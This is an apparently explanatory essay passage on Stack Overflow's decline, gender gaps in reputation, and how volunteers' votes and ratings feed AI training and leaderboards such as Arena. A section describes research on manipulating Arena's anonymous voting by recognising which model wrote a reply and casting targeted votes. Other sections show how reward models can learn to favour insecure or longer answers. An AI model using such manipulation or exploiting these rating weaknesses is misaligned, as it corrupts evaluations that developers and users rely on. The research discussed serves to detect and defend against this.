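To explain the gap in points, May and colleagues used a method that economists use to study differences in pay. It estimates how much of a gap would remain if women and men had the same records. They applied it to the logarithm of points, which limits the influence of the highest scorers. Differences in activity, account age and other measured characteristics explained 89% of the gap. The number of answers alone accounted for 75%, and account age for 22%. (Some smaller factors worked in the opposite direction.)

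The unexplained 11% would leave a woman with about 4% fewer points than a man with the same record. This could reflect discrimination by voters or differences in the quality of posts. A 1% increase in answers also went with a larger increase in points for men (0.58%) than for women (0.45%).

The 89% of the gap that the method explains may still include unfairness. If women write fewer answers because they expect a hostile reception, the method counts the resulting loss of points as explained. The sample also excludes anyone who left before reaching 100 points, so it may miss the people the site discouraged most.

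### What the 2019 rule change did to the gap

May and colleagues also recalculated everyone's total with question upvotes worth 10 points instead of 5. Women's average rose from 55% of men's to 71%, so about a third of the shortfall came from the lower value of question upvotes. They write in the abstract that the change halves the gap, which doesn't match these averages. The median woman went from 73% of the median man's points to 116%. Men still had the higher average because they made up most of the top scorers.

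Stack Overflow made this change retroactively in 2019. If the study's sample is representative, the typical woman's score immediately overtook the typical man's among users with at least 100 points.

But this doesn't mean that more women took part afterwards. May and colleagues warned that men might respond more strongly to the new reward and start asking more questions. They cited an experiment in which maths software with game-like rewards increased boys' motivation to learn but not girls'. Researchers could study the effect on participation by comparing women who gained many points in 2019 with similar women who gained few, and doing the same for men.

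### Barriers that women reported

May and colleagues summarise interviews that Ford and others published in 2016, in which women said they didn't know about some of the site's features, found the size of the community intimidating, and feared they weren't qualified enough to contribute. Points were not the main barrier they described, and doubling the value of a question upvote does little to address these concerns. It may help indirectly, since asking a question doesn't require a person to claim expertise.

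The number of women already taking part may matter too. In a later study, Ford, Harkins and Parnin found that women were more likely to join a discussion on Stack Overflow if they could see other women in it. A small increase in women's participation could therefore lead to more, but each woman who leaves also makes the site less attractive to others. In the company's 2017 survey, only 7.6% of the site's users said they were women, whereas women held about 25% of computing jobs in the United States in 2015.

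### Newcomers and the point thresholds

New users of either sex have often been poorly received. 虎嗅网 cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by newcomers, which found that other users had closed, left unanswered or marked down 49% of them without giving a reason. Without a similar figure for experienced users, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to being new. A question may also go unanswered because nobody knows the answer.

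The privilege thresholds added to the difficulty, because many newcomers didn't have the 15 points needed to upvote the person who had helped them. Until 2019, someone who only asked questions needed three upvotes to reach 15 points, and since then two have been enough.

No study seems to have tested whether the thresholds themselves drive newcomers away. Jiang's experiment suggests that privileges matter little to people who have already answered a question, but those people had got past the first obstacles. Researchers could compare askers who finished their first month just below 15 points with those just above. If voting makes people feel that they belong, more of those above 15 should return. The "free votes" that the company introduced in November 2025 removed this barrier to voting, but by then few newcomers were arriving.

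Personal help may do more for new users than lower reputation thresholds would. In a 2018 study by Ford and others that May and colleagues describe, mentors helped new users improve their questions before posting them. These users asked better questions than a control group and were more likely to feel part of the community. Mentoring takes experienced volunteers' time, so it would be hard to offer to everyone.

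### The fall in questions

Stack Overflow received 1,304 new questions in July 2026, according to 虎嗅网, down from the 2014 peak of about 207,000 a month. The number depends on when someone runs the count. In October 2026, KIberblick found 1,175 for July. Deleted questions could explain the lower July count, but not why the June count rose from 1,072 to 1,705 between the two articles. These differences are tiny compared with the decline. The yearly totals below are from 虎嗅网.

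| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.18 million |
| 2018 | 1.88 million |
| 2020 | 1.85 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 million |
| 2023 | 0.79 million |
| 2024 | 0.40 million |
| 2025 | 0.11 million |

The number of new questions on the site fell by 39% in the six years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, then by about 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. So the site already had a problem, at least with its supply of new questions, but the collapse came after people could ask an AI.

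The pattern across subjects also suggests that AI caused much of the later fall. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites del Rio-Chanona and others, who found that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. It fell most for the most widely used programming languages, which have the most examples in language models' training data. The paper also cites Gallea, who found that the remaining questions were more complex and better documented. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many routine questions seem to have moved to AI tools, while newer kinds of problems still needed people, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*.

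AI use has kept growing. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of the developers it surveyed used AI tools in 2023 and 79% in 2025. Among students, the share rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. Students are the most likely to have basic questions, which used to bring newcomers to the site.

### Who left first

The early losses were mostly among newer users. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* reports that Burtch and others found the decline concentrated among people with few ties to the community, while experienced contributors stayed active. Their data end in March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT appeared.

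A more recent study found a similar pattern on other sites. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Junlei Du and others on seven Stack Exchange communities. On the sites where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. A site can run for some time on its existing regulars, but it will eventually need to replace them.

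Kenny Ching's working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, seems to suggest the opposite. Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to Infrastructure News, low-reputation users tended to leave first, but departures among high-reputation users sped up over time and steadily closed the gap. Departures among less established users did not speed up in the same way.

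These results can be reconciled. If 10% of newcomers leave every month, and the monthly rate among experts rises from 2% to 5%, newcomers are still leaving twice as fast as experts. Burtch and others would see a decline concentrated among newcomers, and Ching would see experts leaving at an increasing rate. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) goes too far in describing those who leave as disproportionately the most skilled.

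Ching's result is harder to reconcile with the stable core of regulars that Du and others found. The sites were different, and perhaps the people were too. Users keep their reputation points when they stop contributing, so someone with 10,000 points may be a committed regular or may have earned nearly all of them in 2012 and been losing interest since.

The way researchers define a departure can also affect the result. If they treat a user's last post as the date of leaving, many people who post only every few months will seem to leave near the end of the data, though many of them are just between posts. Requiring a long silence before counting anyone as gone would reduce this problem. Because the least committed people leave a group first, the departure rate among the remaining low-reputation users may also fall over time. This would narrow the gap with experts even if the experts' behaviour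 had not changed, but it wouldn't explain a rising rate among the experts.

### Why experts might leave

Ching's explanation is "signal compression". When AI lets anyone produce an answer that looks expert, a good answer no longer shows that its author knows the subject. People who have spent years learning the subject have the most to lose, so they stop contributing. This explanation fits the evidence that some people answer partly to impress employers.

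However, ChatGPT can't have been the original cause if experts began leaving faster before its release at the end of November 2022. The closure of Stack Overflow's job service that March may also have made a high score less useful to people looking for work. Many programmers still want human help. 虎嗅网 cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI output, and 75% said they would ask a person when they didn't trust an AI's answer.

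Researchers could test Ching's explanation by comparing experts who use their real names and link to a professional profile with anonymous experts who have similar scores and answer questions on the same subjects. If experts are leaving because the signal to employers has weakened, the named ones should be leaving faster. May and colleagues collected this kind of profile information in 2018, so the comparison is feasible.

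Experts may also be leaving because they have less to do. By KIberblick's counts, monthly questions fell 84% between November 2022 and December 2024. The remaining questions are harder, so they take longer to answer, and fewer visitors upvote the answers. This would explain departures in 2024 or 2025 well, but those in 2022 less well, because people still posted more than 1.3 million questions that year.

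The effects of the question shortage and the weaker signal will be hard to separate, because both should be worst in subjects that AI handles well. An expert on a popular language such as Python has lost questions to AI and also has to compete with AI-written answers. It would be most informative to look at subjects where questions declined for another reason, such as programmers no longer using a particular tool. If experts leave those subjects just as quickly, the shortage of questions is probably enough to explain their departure.

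Users often blame strict moderation for the decline in questions. 虎嗅网 says the site began closing duplicate and unsuitable questions more aggressively in 2014, when monthly questions peaked. In the online discussion that KIberblick describes, many people blamed quick closures and a harsh tone towards beginners, while others blamed AI. Wachs and colleagues cite indirect evidence from Reddit, where programming communities have stronger social ties and had no comparable drop after ChatGPT's release. But Reddit's users also share news and opinions, which a chatbot is less likely to replace.

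Moderation probably explains the loss of askers better than the loss of experts, since experts often do the moderating. It could still have driven experts away indirectly by reducing the number of questions. According to The News International, Ching's figures show that the top contributors left mainly because of AI, not moderation. The timing of their departures can't establish this, because years of strict moderation could have weakened the community so that it broke up quickly once people had an alternative.

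Some people left or protested because companies were using their work to train AI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* cites a May 2024 report in Ars Technica that Stack Overflow users had sabotaged their own posts after the company made a deal with OpenAI. Nobody seems to have measured how many high-reputation users left for this reason, and anger about the deal can't explain departures that began two years earlier.

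The best evidence that this kind of objection changes behaviour comes from Unsplash, a photo-sharing site. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peukert and others, which found that contributors uploaded less and left at higher rates after their photographs appeared in a dataset for training AI. Programmers may react differently, because a photographer can lose a sale to an AI-generated picture, whereas a programmer who explains an error message was already giving the answer away.

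### The company's reply

On October 29, 2026, Stack Overflow responded to reports of its decline with a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated", which Slashdot quotes at length. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. The company also says that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI.

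Stack Overflow also argues that the public site is only one part of its business. It sells companies a private system for organising their knowledge, and AI developers use its archive to train and improve their models. It has opened a test version of a site where AI agents share solutions. In September it brought back Developer Story, a profile that lets programmers show employers what they have contributed, which could restore some of the career value experts have lost.

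This is a reasonable defence of the company and its archive, but it doesn't address the concern about new contributions from volunteers. People who have left the site altogether are also less likely to answer its survey.

Advanced questions may have risen only as a share of the total. If just 5% of the questions in March 2014 were advanced, that would be more than 10,000 in one month, over ten times the total number of questions people posted in September 2026.

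## What happens when AI is trained or ranked on volunteers' votes?

Volunteers post far less on Stack Overflow than they used to, but AI developers can still train models on the votes already cast there. These votes are a kind of preference data, which records which of two or more answers people judged better. A model trained only to continue text can write both good and bad answers, because its training text contains plenty of both. Developers use preference data to make the good ones more likely.

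*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) outlines a common way to train AI on people's judgements. People first write examples of good replies, and the developers train the model to imitate them. People then compare several replies to the same request, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer by giving each one a score. Finally, the developers train the first model to write replies that get high scores. Nobody has to read these replies, so a limited amount of human judgement can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model is trained only on which replies people chose, not on their reasons, so if people usually choose the longer of two replies, it can learn to reward length.

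### Stack Exchange votes as training data

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic took some of their preference data directly from question-answering sites. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer on Stack Exchange a training score:

s = round(log₂(1 + v)) + a

Here v is the answer's number of votes, and a is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 if not. Answers with negative votes got a score of −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better, which gave them 5.8 million pairs for training.

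In Fischer and colleagues' study of Java code, insecure answers averaged 14 votes and secure ones averaged 5.

| Answer | Votes | log₂(1 + v) | Score if the asker accepted neither | Score if the asker accepted the secure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 14 | 3.91 | 4 | 4 |
| Secure | 5 | 2.58 | 3 | 4 |

If the asker accepted neither, the pair enters the training data with the insecure answer marked as better. If the asker accepted the secure answer, the scores are equal, so the researchers can't use the pair.

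During training, the model gives each answer in a pair a number r, and its error is

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

The error is 0.69 if the model gives both answers the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the model scores the "good" answer two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the "bad" one higher by two points. Training reduces the error, so this pair would push the model towards favouring the insecure answer.

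The logarithm does little to limit the influence of very popular answers, because only the order of the two scores matters. A pair with 10,000 votes against 10 has the same effect as one with 30 against 10. The logarithm and the rounding mainly remove pairs with close vote counts. For example, answers with 11 and 21 votes can't form a pair because both score 4.

Comparing answers to the same question keeps page traffic from being mistaken for quality, but early answers still have an advantage. In the earlier example, where the better answer arrives a year late, the worse answer has 132 votes and the better one has 24 a year after the better one is posted. The formula scores them 7 and 5, so the model would learn to prefer the worse answer. The formula may also count the asker's opinion twice, because acceptance adds a point and also seems to attract votes. Voters' preference for long answers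 and their difficulty spotting security flaws would also carry over to the model.

### What the model learned from the votes

Askell and colleagues used the votes in an intermediate stage of training, then finished training on a much smaller set of comparisons for a particular task. The Stack Exchange pairs made up about 70% of the intermediate data. The rest was 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after somebody undid suspected vandalism.

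This stage helped with tasks that have little to do with forums, such as choosing the better summary of an article or judging whether an action is morally acceptable. It made the larger models significantly more accurate when the final stage had only 500 pairs, and still helped, but less, with 5,000. People's votes therefore seem to contain some general information about quality.

Askell and colleagues got better results when they split each pair into two examples, with the preferred answer labelled "good" and the other "bad", than when they trained models on the ranking itself. After 500 pairs of final training, the models trained on labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate. The researchers think a model often has to "unlearn" a forum's ranking before it can learn a different one.

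Final training might therefore also remove some of the voters' biases, but there seems to be no published test of this. One could adapt Hart and Sarma's experiment by giving the model pairs of correct answers that differ in length, before and after final training. Pairs of working programs, one secure and one insecure, would test for the bias that matters most to programmers.

Better labels wouldn't solve every problem. Askell and colleagues used about 500,000 functions to train models to recognise working code, and ran tests instead of counting votes to decide which functions were correct. Even then, choosing from more attempts sometimes made the model's top choice less likely to be correct, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the model scores highly. A reward model trained on votes could make the same kind of mistake and would also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

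### Points for training a chatbot

Unlike Stack Exchange's voters, OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were producing training data. The project, organised through the open AI group LAION, began in January 2023 and aimed to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 people wrote requests and the replies an assistant should give, and rated or ranked one another's work. The project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 8,576 of them written by machines, and 461,292 quality ratings.

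The project rewarded volunteers with points, levels, and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A reply written as the assistant earned more points than an opening request because it took more work. Volunteers received many of the points only later, if others ranked the message highly and didn't mark it as spam, and they could lose points for a bad message. As on Stack Overflow, points depended mostly on other users' opinions.

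Even with the lower reward, volunteers wrote so many opening requests that the project had to choose by lottery which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 (78%) consisted of a single request that nobody had answered, and only 10,968 were complete. No experiment seems to have compared volunteers who earned points with volunteers who didn't, so nobody knows whether the imbalance would have been worse without points.

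Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and a voting rule combined their rankings. If two people ranked three replies A, B, C and a third ranked them B, A, C, the combined order was A, B, C. Moderators could consult a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most downvotes, reports and negative labels. They banned people who posted text from ChatGPT and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model".

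Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with a program that detects offensive language. On average, it rated deleted messages as more offensive than those that stayed, with obscenity scores of about 2.0% and 0.6%. This suggests that moderators removed some unpleasant material, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies were accurate. The guidelines did include instructions for raters to put factual accuracy first, research claims, and skip a rating if they weren't sure.

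The project also gave volunteers mixed messages about length. It told writers to be concise and rankers not to judge a reply by its length, but the page for writing replies had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones.

### Whose preferences OpenAssistant recorded

A small number of very active volunteers supplied much of the data, as on Stack Overflow. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% said they were male, and the median age was 26. These respondents made up only about 2% of the volunteers and came from the project's chat server, so the figures describe the most involved volunteers better than the rest. About 96% of respondents were glad to have contributed, although 41% found the tasks repetitive.

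Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most active people. The same must be true of Stack Exchange votes. However, a reader who sees 50 upvotes on an answer there knows they came from programmers on that site, while chatbot users can't see whose preferences shaped the replies they get.

The data helped some models more than others. On a group of standard tests, a model called Falcon rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on OpenAssistant conversations, while one called Pythia stayed at 60.3. Adding the volunteers' rankings to their written examples raised another model's rating in comparisons with other chatbots from 979 to 1,068, but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. The fall may be due to chance, since this was only one model, or rankings may reward a good manner more than working code. Kilcher and colleagues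 suspect that another weakness was training the reward model on volunteers' rankings of replies written by people, when it had to judge replies written by a machine.

OpenAssistant closed in October 2023, after less than ten months. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that founder Yannic Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had trained models on its data, but said that it could no longer justify the cost of servers and moderation. A commenter on the project's GitHub page wrote that many contributors had lost interest and left. The final dataset is still free to download, according to LAION.

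### Voting between anonymous models

Arena is a site that asks volunteers to rank AI models, whereas OpenAssistant ranked the volunteers themselves. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors aren't paid, but they get both replies for free.

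Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because a model that wins 70% of its contests with weak opponents may be worse than one that wins half of its contests with the best. It uses a method that takes opponents into account and gives each model a rating like a chess player's. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, and we leave out ties, the chance that a visitor prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

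A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of votes. The leading models are much closer. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1,507 points, and every model in the top ten had at least 1,492. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of votes, so visitors would hardly notice the difference between first place and tenth. Claude Fable 5's rating, based on 27,189 votes, had a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points.

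Companies whose models write answers on Arena have a reason to seek votes, just as people who write answers on Stack Overflow do. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that billions of dollars of investment depend on how models score there. Companies can also put far more effort into winning votes than a programmer who wants a badge can.

### Style, length and dishonest votes

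A model can win votes by writing in a style that voters like. In a 2024 post called *Does Style Matter?*, Arena's organisers added measures of length and formatting to their rating method to estimate how models would rank if their replies looked alike. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tested, and several small models that wrote long, neatly formatted replies fell in the ranking. As on question-answering sites, a longer reply may also be more complete, so correcting for length can remove some of the credit for real quality.

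The correction also can't show which replies are right. Visitors may ask about things they don't know, and they vote within minutes, usually before they have tried the advice. In January, The Next Web (2026) noted research suggesting that such voting may favour superficially appealing replies over technically correct ones.

People could also vote dishonestly. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for a voter to favour one company, but a model's replies have recognisable patterns. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers identified the model behind a reply more than 95% of the time. They estimated from a simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's rank. They worked with Arena's organisers on defences, such as limits on how quickly one person can vote. As with voting rings on Stack Overflow, there seems to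 be no public estimate of how many real votes are dishonest.

### The dispute over private testing

A company can also gain an advantage when every vote is honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models, with most of their data from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

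Testing several versions and announcing only the best score can inflate a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that each have a true rating of 1,400 points. After 3,000 votes each, chance would typically move a rating up or down by about 6 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would be about 1,412 on average, and the company could announce that figure.

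Arena replied that the effect is small and temporary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the estimate above, and correctly pointed out that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. But 11 points would be enough to move a model past most of the top ten in September 2026, and a company gets most of its publicity in the first few days. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena marked one new Google model as preliminary in the September 2026 ranking.

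Arena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. This is true if the versions differ in quality and voters can tell, but if they differ mainly in tone, the company will find the tone that voters like. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it.

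Singh and colleagues also objected to how the data was distributed. Each contest gives the companies involved an example of what people ask and prefer, which they can use for training. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download had received 29.7% between them. Another 41 models, whose makers had published more than the finished model, had received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% that the researchers' two groups of open models add up to. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

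Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help by training models on different amounts of it. When they raised its share of the training data from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. The objection is fair if the figure is used to estimate points gained on Arena. The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at the sort of question Arena's visitors ask without necessarily improving at anything else.

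Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating depends on the opponents and questions it faced while active, so it may not be comparable with newer ratings. In its reply, Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought that Arena showed them too rarely. Arena depends on the large companies that supply the most popular models. Companies can also influence rankings that don't use votes. Reiter (2025) describes a case in which an outside tester got much lower results for OpenAI's o1 model on a programming test than OpenAI had reported.

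### Arena as a business

Those companies are now Arena's customers too. It began selling detailed evaluations in September 2025, and by June 2026 its income had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). By then, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons. Yupp, which the article describes as the only other start-up of its kind, closed in March 2026.

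In October, Arena raised $200 million from investors who valued it at $3.1 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks, and has released an index of how far AI departs from human values. Measuring accuracy separately could show how often visitors prefer the less accurate of two replies, which votes alone can't show.

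Arena's income depends on votes from unpaid visitors. Some Stack Overflow users protested when the company sold access to their answers, but Arena's voters may react differently, since choosing between two replies takes much less time than writing an answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether visitors vote less, or less carefully, when they know that Arena sells the results.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

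Stack Overflow is now trying to collect knowledge from AI systems as well as supply it to them. On June 10, 2026, it opened a public beta of Stack Overflow for Agents, a site for AI programs that write and repair code with little supervision. Stack Overflow (2026) presented it as a response to the shift from writing code to directing agents that write it. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) explains that agents keep rediscovering the same fixes because they don't share what they learn.

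Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) describes how the site is meant to work. An agent searches for a known solution before it starts a task. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post for its human operator to review before publication. Other agents and developers who try the fix can then report whether it worked and what they had to change. An automatic check of the code is supposed to stop bad fixes before they reach a human moderator. Each agent signs in through its operator's Stack Overflow account, so the operator's reputation is at risk if the agent posts poor content.

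Reports from agents that have run a fix could be better evidence than upvotes from people who have only read it. They could also arrive quickly after a software update breaks an old answer. But they would share the main weakness of votes on code. A fix can work and still be insecure, and truthful reports of success wouldn't reveal the flaw, however many there were.

Many agents also run on the same few models, so their reports may not be independent. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of overlooking a flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%, the same as for one agent.

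Linking agents to human accounts should discourage careless posting, but it could also encourage point-chasing if operators earn points for what their agents post. An agent could draft hundreds of answers in an evening, far more than a person could write. The operator would have to review them all, and might approve most without reading them.

There seems to be no published evidence yet on how accurate the posts are, how many bad ones the checks stop, or whether agents that use the site finish more tasks. Tech Times' claim that the design keeps out false fixes describes the design's purpose, not a measured result. Velosa, in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, reports that the announcement had a score of −48 on the forum where users discuss the site. Many of the users who voted therefore disliked the idea, but the score doesn't measure whether it works.

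The company has a commercial reason to continue in any case. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company argues that records of real failures and the fixes people adopted could be useful to AI developers, and it plans a private version for businesses. It could test the public version fairly easily by giving agents access to the site on a random half of their tasks. Specialists who don't know which tasks had access could then check whether the finished code runs and whether it has security flaws.

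## How can feedback be rewarded when nobody can check it cheaply?

Stack Overflow could hire specialists to check a sample of its agents' code, but AI developers also depend on a huge number of judgements that are harder to check. These come from feedback providers, the people who rate, compare, correct or write the material used to train and test AI systems. Developers often ask for this help because they don't know the right answer themselves, so they have to reward good judgement that they can't easily recognise.

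*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model. The paper also describes how raters can save effort by judging whether a reply sounds authoritative, which is much quicker than finding out whether it is true. If both kinds of rating pay the same, the developer may end up training a model to sound authoritative.

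### Hidden test items

Developers can mix in items whose answers they already know. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes an early success, reCAPTCHA, which asked website visitors to type two distorted words. The system already had the answer for one. The other was a word that software had failed to read in a scanned book. Visitors couldn't tell which was which, so they had to try to get both right. If they typed the known word correctly, the system accepted their answer for the other. reCAPTCHA transcribed more than 440 million words this way, with an accuracy above 99%.

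Preferences are harder to test because careful people can disagree about which reply is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried hidden tests on 90 paid raters. Each rater chose the safer chatbot reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half their basic pay. For 45 raters, the tests looked like ordinary comparisons but had nearly certain answers, while the other 45 saw tests that contained an instruction to choose a particular reply.

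| Type of test | Accuracy on other items among raters who passed | Accuracy among raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test identified the more accurate raters. The gap was larger for the ordinary-looking tests, but with so few people the difference between 11 and 7 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because all 90 raters could earn it. The seven other items had fairly clear answers too, so the tests might be a worse guide to accuracy on difficult items.

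A developer also has to decide how many tests to set and how many mistakes to allow. The table shows the chance of passing for a careful rater who gets 90% of two-way choices right and for someone who clicks at random.

| Rule for passing | Careful rater | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 tests | 81% | 25% |
| All 10 of 10 tests | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least 8 of 10 tests | 93% | 5% |

Requiring a perfect score on ten tests would reject most careful raters. Allowing two mistakes works much better, but a rater who is almost certain to pass can take a little less care and still expect the bonus. Liu and colleagues proved that this makes extra tests less useful than they would be if raters didn't adjust their effort, in which case the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of tests, n. If the developer adjusts the bonus to keep effort at the desired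 level, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 tests to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

The tests can also introduce a bias. For theirs, Liu and colleagues used the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of comparisons. This is an easy way to find clear cases, but it selects the ones that AI can already judge. A rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot would probably pass, then repeat the chatbot's mistakes on the harder items.

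Askers and voters on Stack Overflow could see whether code ran but often missed security flaws. If the same is true of paid raters, they could pass tests based on code that fails to run without being able to recognise insecure code. A developer could add known security flaws to the tests, but would have to think of each type of flaw in advance.

### Bonuses for agreement

A developer with no known answers to check against can reward raters for agreeing with one another. Liu and Miao describe the ESP Game, in which two strangers saw the same picture and earned points when they typed the same label. They couldn't communicate, so the best strategy was usually to type something true and obvious. The game also banned the most common labels for some pictures, which pushed players towards more specific ones.

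Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other works poorly when the obvious answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a program that works but is insecure. A security specialist who reports the flaw will match a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time, compared with 70% for one who ignores it. The specialist therefore earns less money for giving the developer the most valuable information. OpenAssistant's points carried a similar risk, since volunteers earned many of them when others ranked their messages highly.

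Raters can also agree without reading anything. If everyone always chooses the first reply, they all match every time and collect the full bonus.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of rules that reward a rater whose answers help to predict other raters' answers, without requiring anyone to know the truth. In one simple version, two raters each earn 1 point if they agree on an item they have both judged. They each lose 1 point if their choices match on two unrelated items, one judged by each rater. Raters who choose "A" every time match in both comparisons, so the penalty cancels the reward.

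If two raters each identify the better reply 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on a shared item 68% of the time. Both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they rate different, unrelated items, their answers match half the time by chance, because the better reply is equally likely to be labeled A or B.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average score |
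|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose "A" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Choose the longer reply | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under this rule, raters earn more by judging honestly than by always choosing "A" or guessing. But if both raters choose the longer reply, they earn almost three times as much as honest raters, as long as length is unrelated to which reply is labelled A. They also don't have to read the replies.

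When both raters use the same method, neither gains by switching alone. If one judges honestly and the other picks the longer reply, and length is unrelated to quality, they agree only half the time and both earn 0. Either method can therefore last if raters expect others to use it. Raters would only need to guess which feature others were using, whereas members of a voting ring have to make an arrangement.

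Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem affects every rule that rewards people based only on their reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Their main example was students grading one another's essays, where the graders can see length and spelling at a glance.

The proof depends on swapping two signals. A rule might give students a larger reward when everyone reports an essay's quality than when everyone reports its length. But in another set of essays, judgements of quality could follow the pattern that length followed in the first set, and vice versa. The rule would then give a larger reward for reporting length. Studying the reports alone would not fix this, because they don't show which signal the students used.

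Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. None of the four involved people judging chatbots.

Whether raters gain by being honest also depends on how a company turns scores into money. According to Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, existing rules give honest raters the highest average score, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. But many companies pay a bonus only above some cutoff. An honest rater might reliably score about 0.18, while a gambler averages 0.10 but has a one-in-five chance of scoring 0.50. If the bonus starts at 0.40, the gambler is more likely to get it. The researchers propose a rule for questions with two possible answers under which an honest rater is at least as likely as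 anyone else to pass any given cutoff.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models instead of people. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps an expert model predict other models' answers, and the paper reports that it resists deception. This could reduce the need for human raters, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, just as human raters may share a preference for longer answers.

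### Checking a few answers

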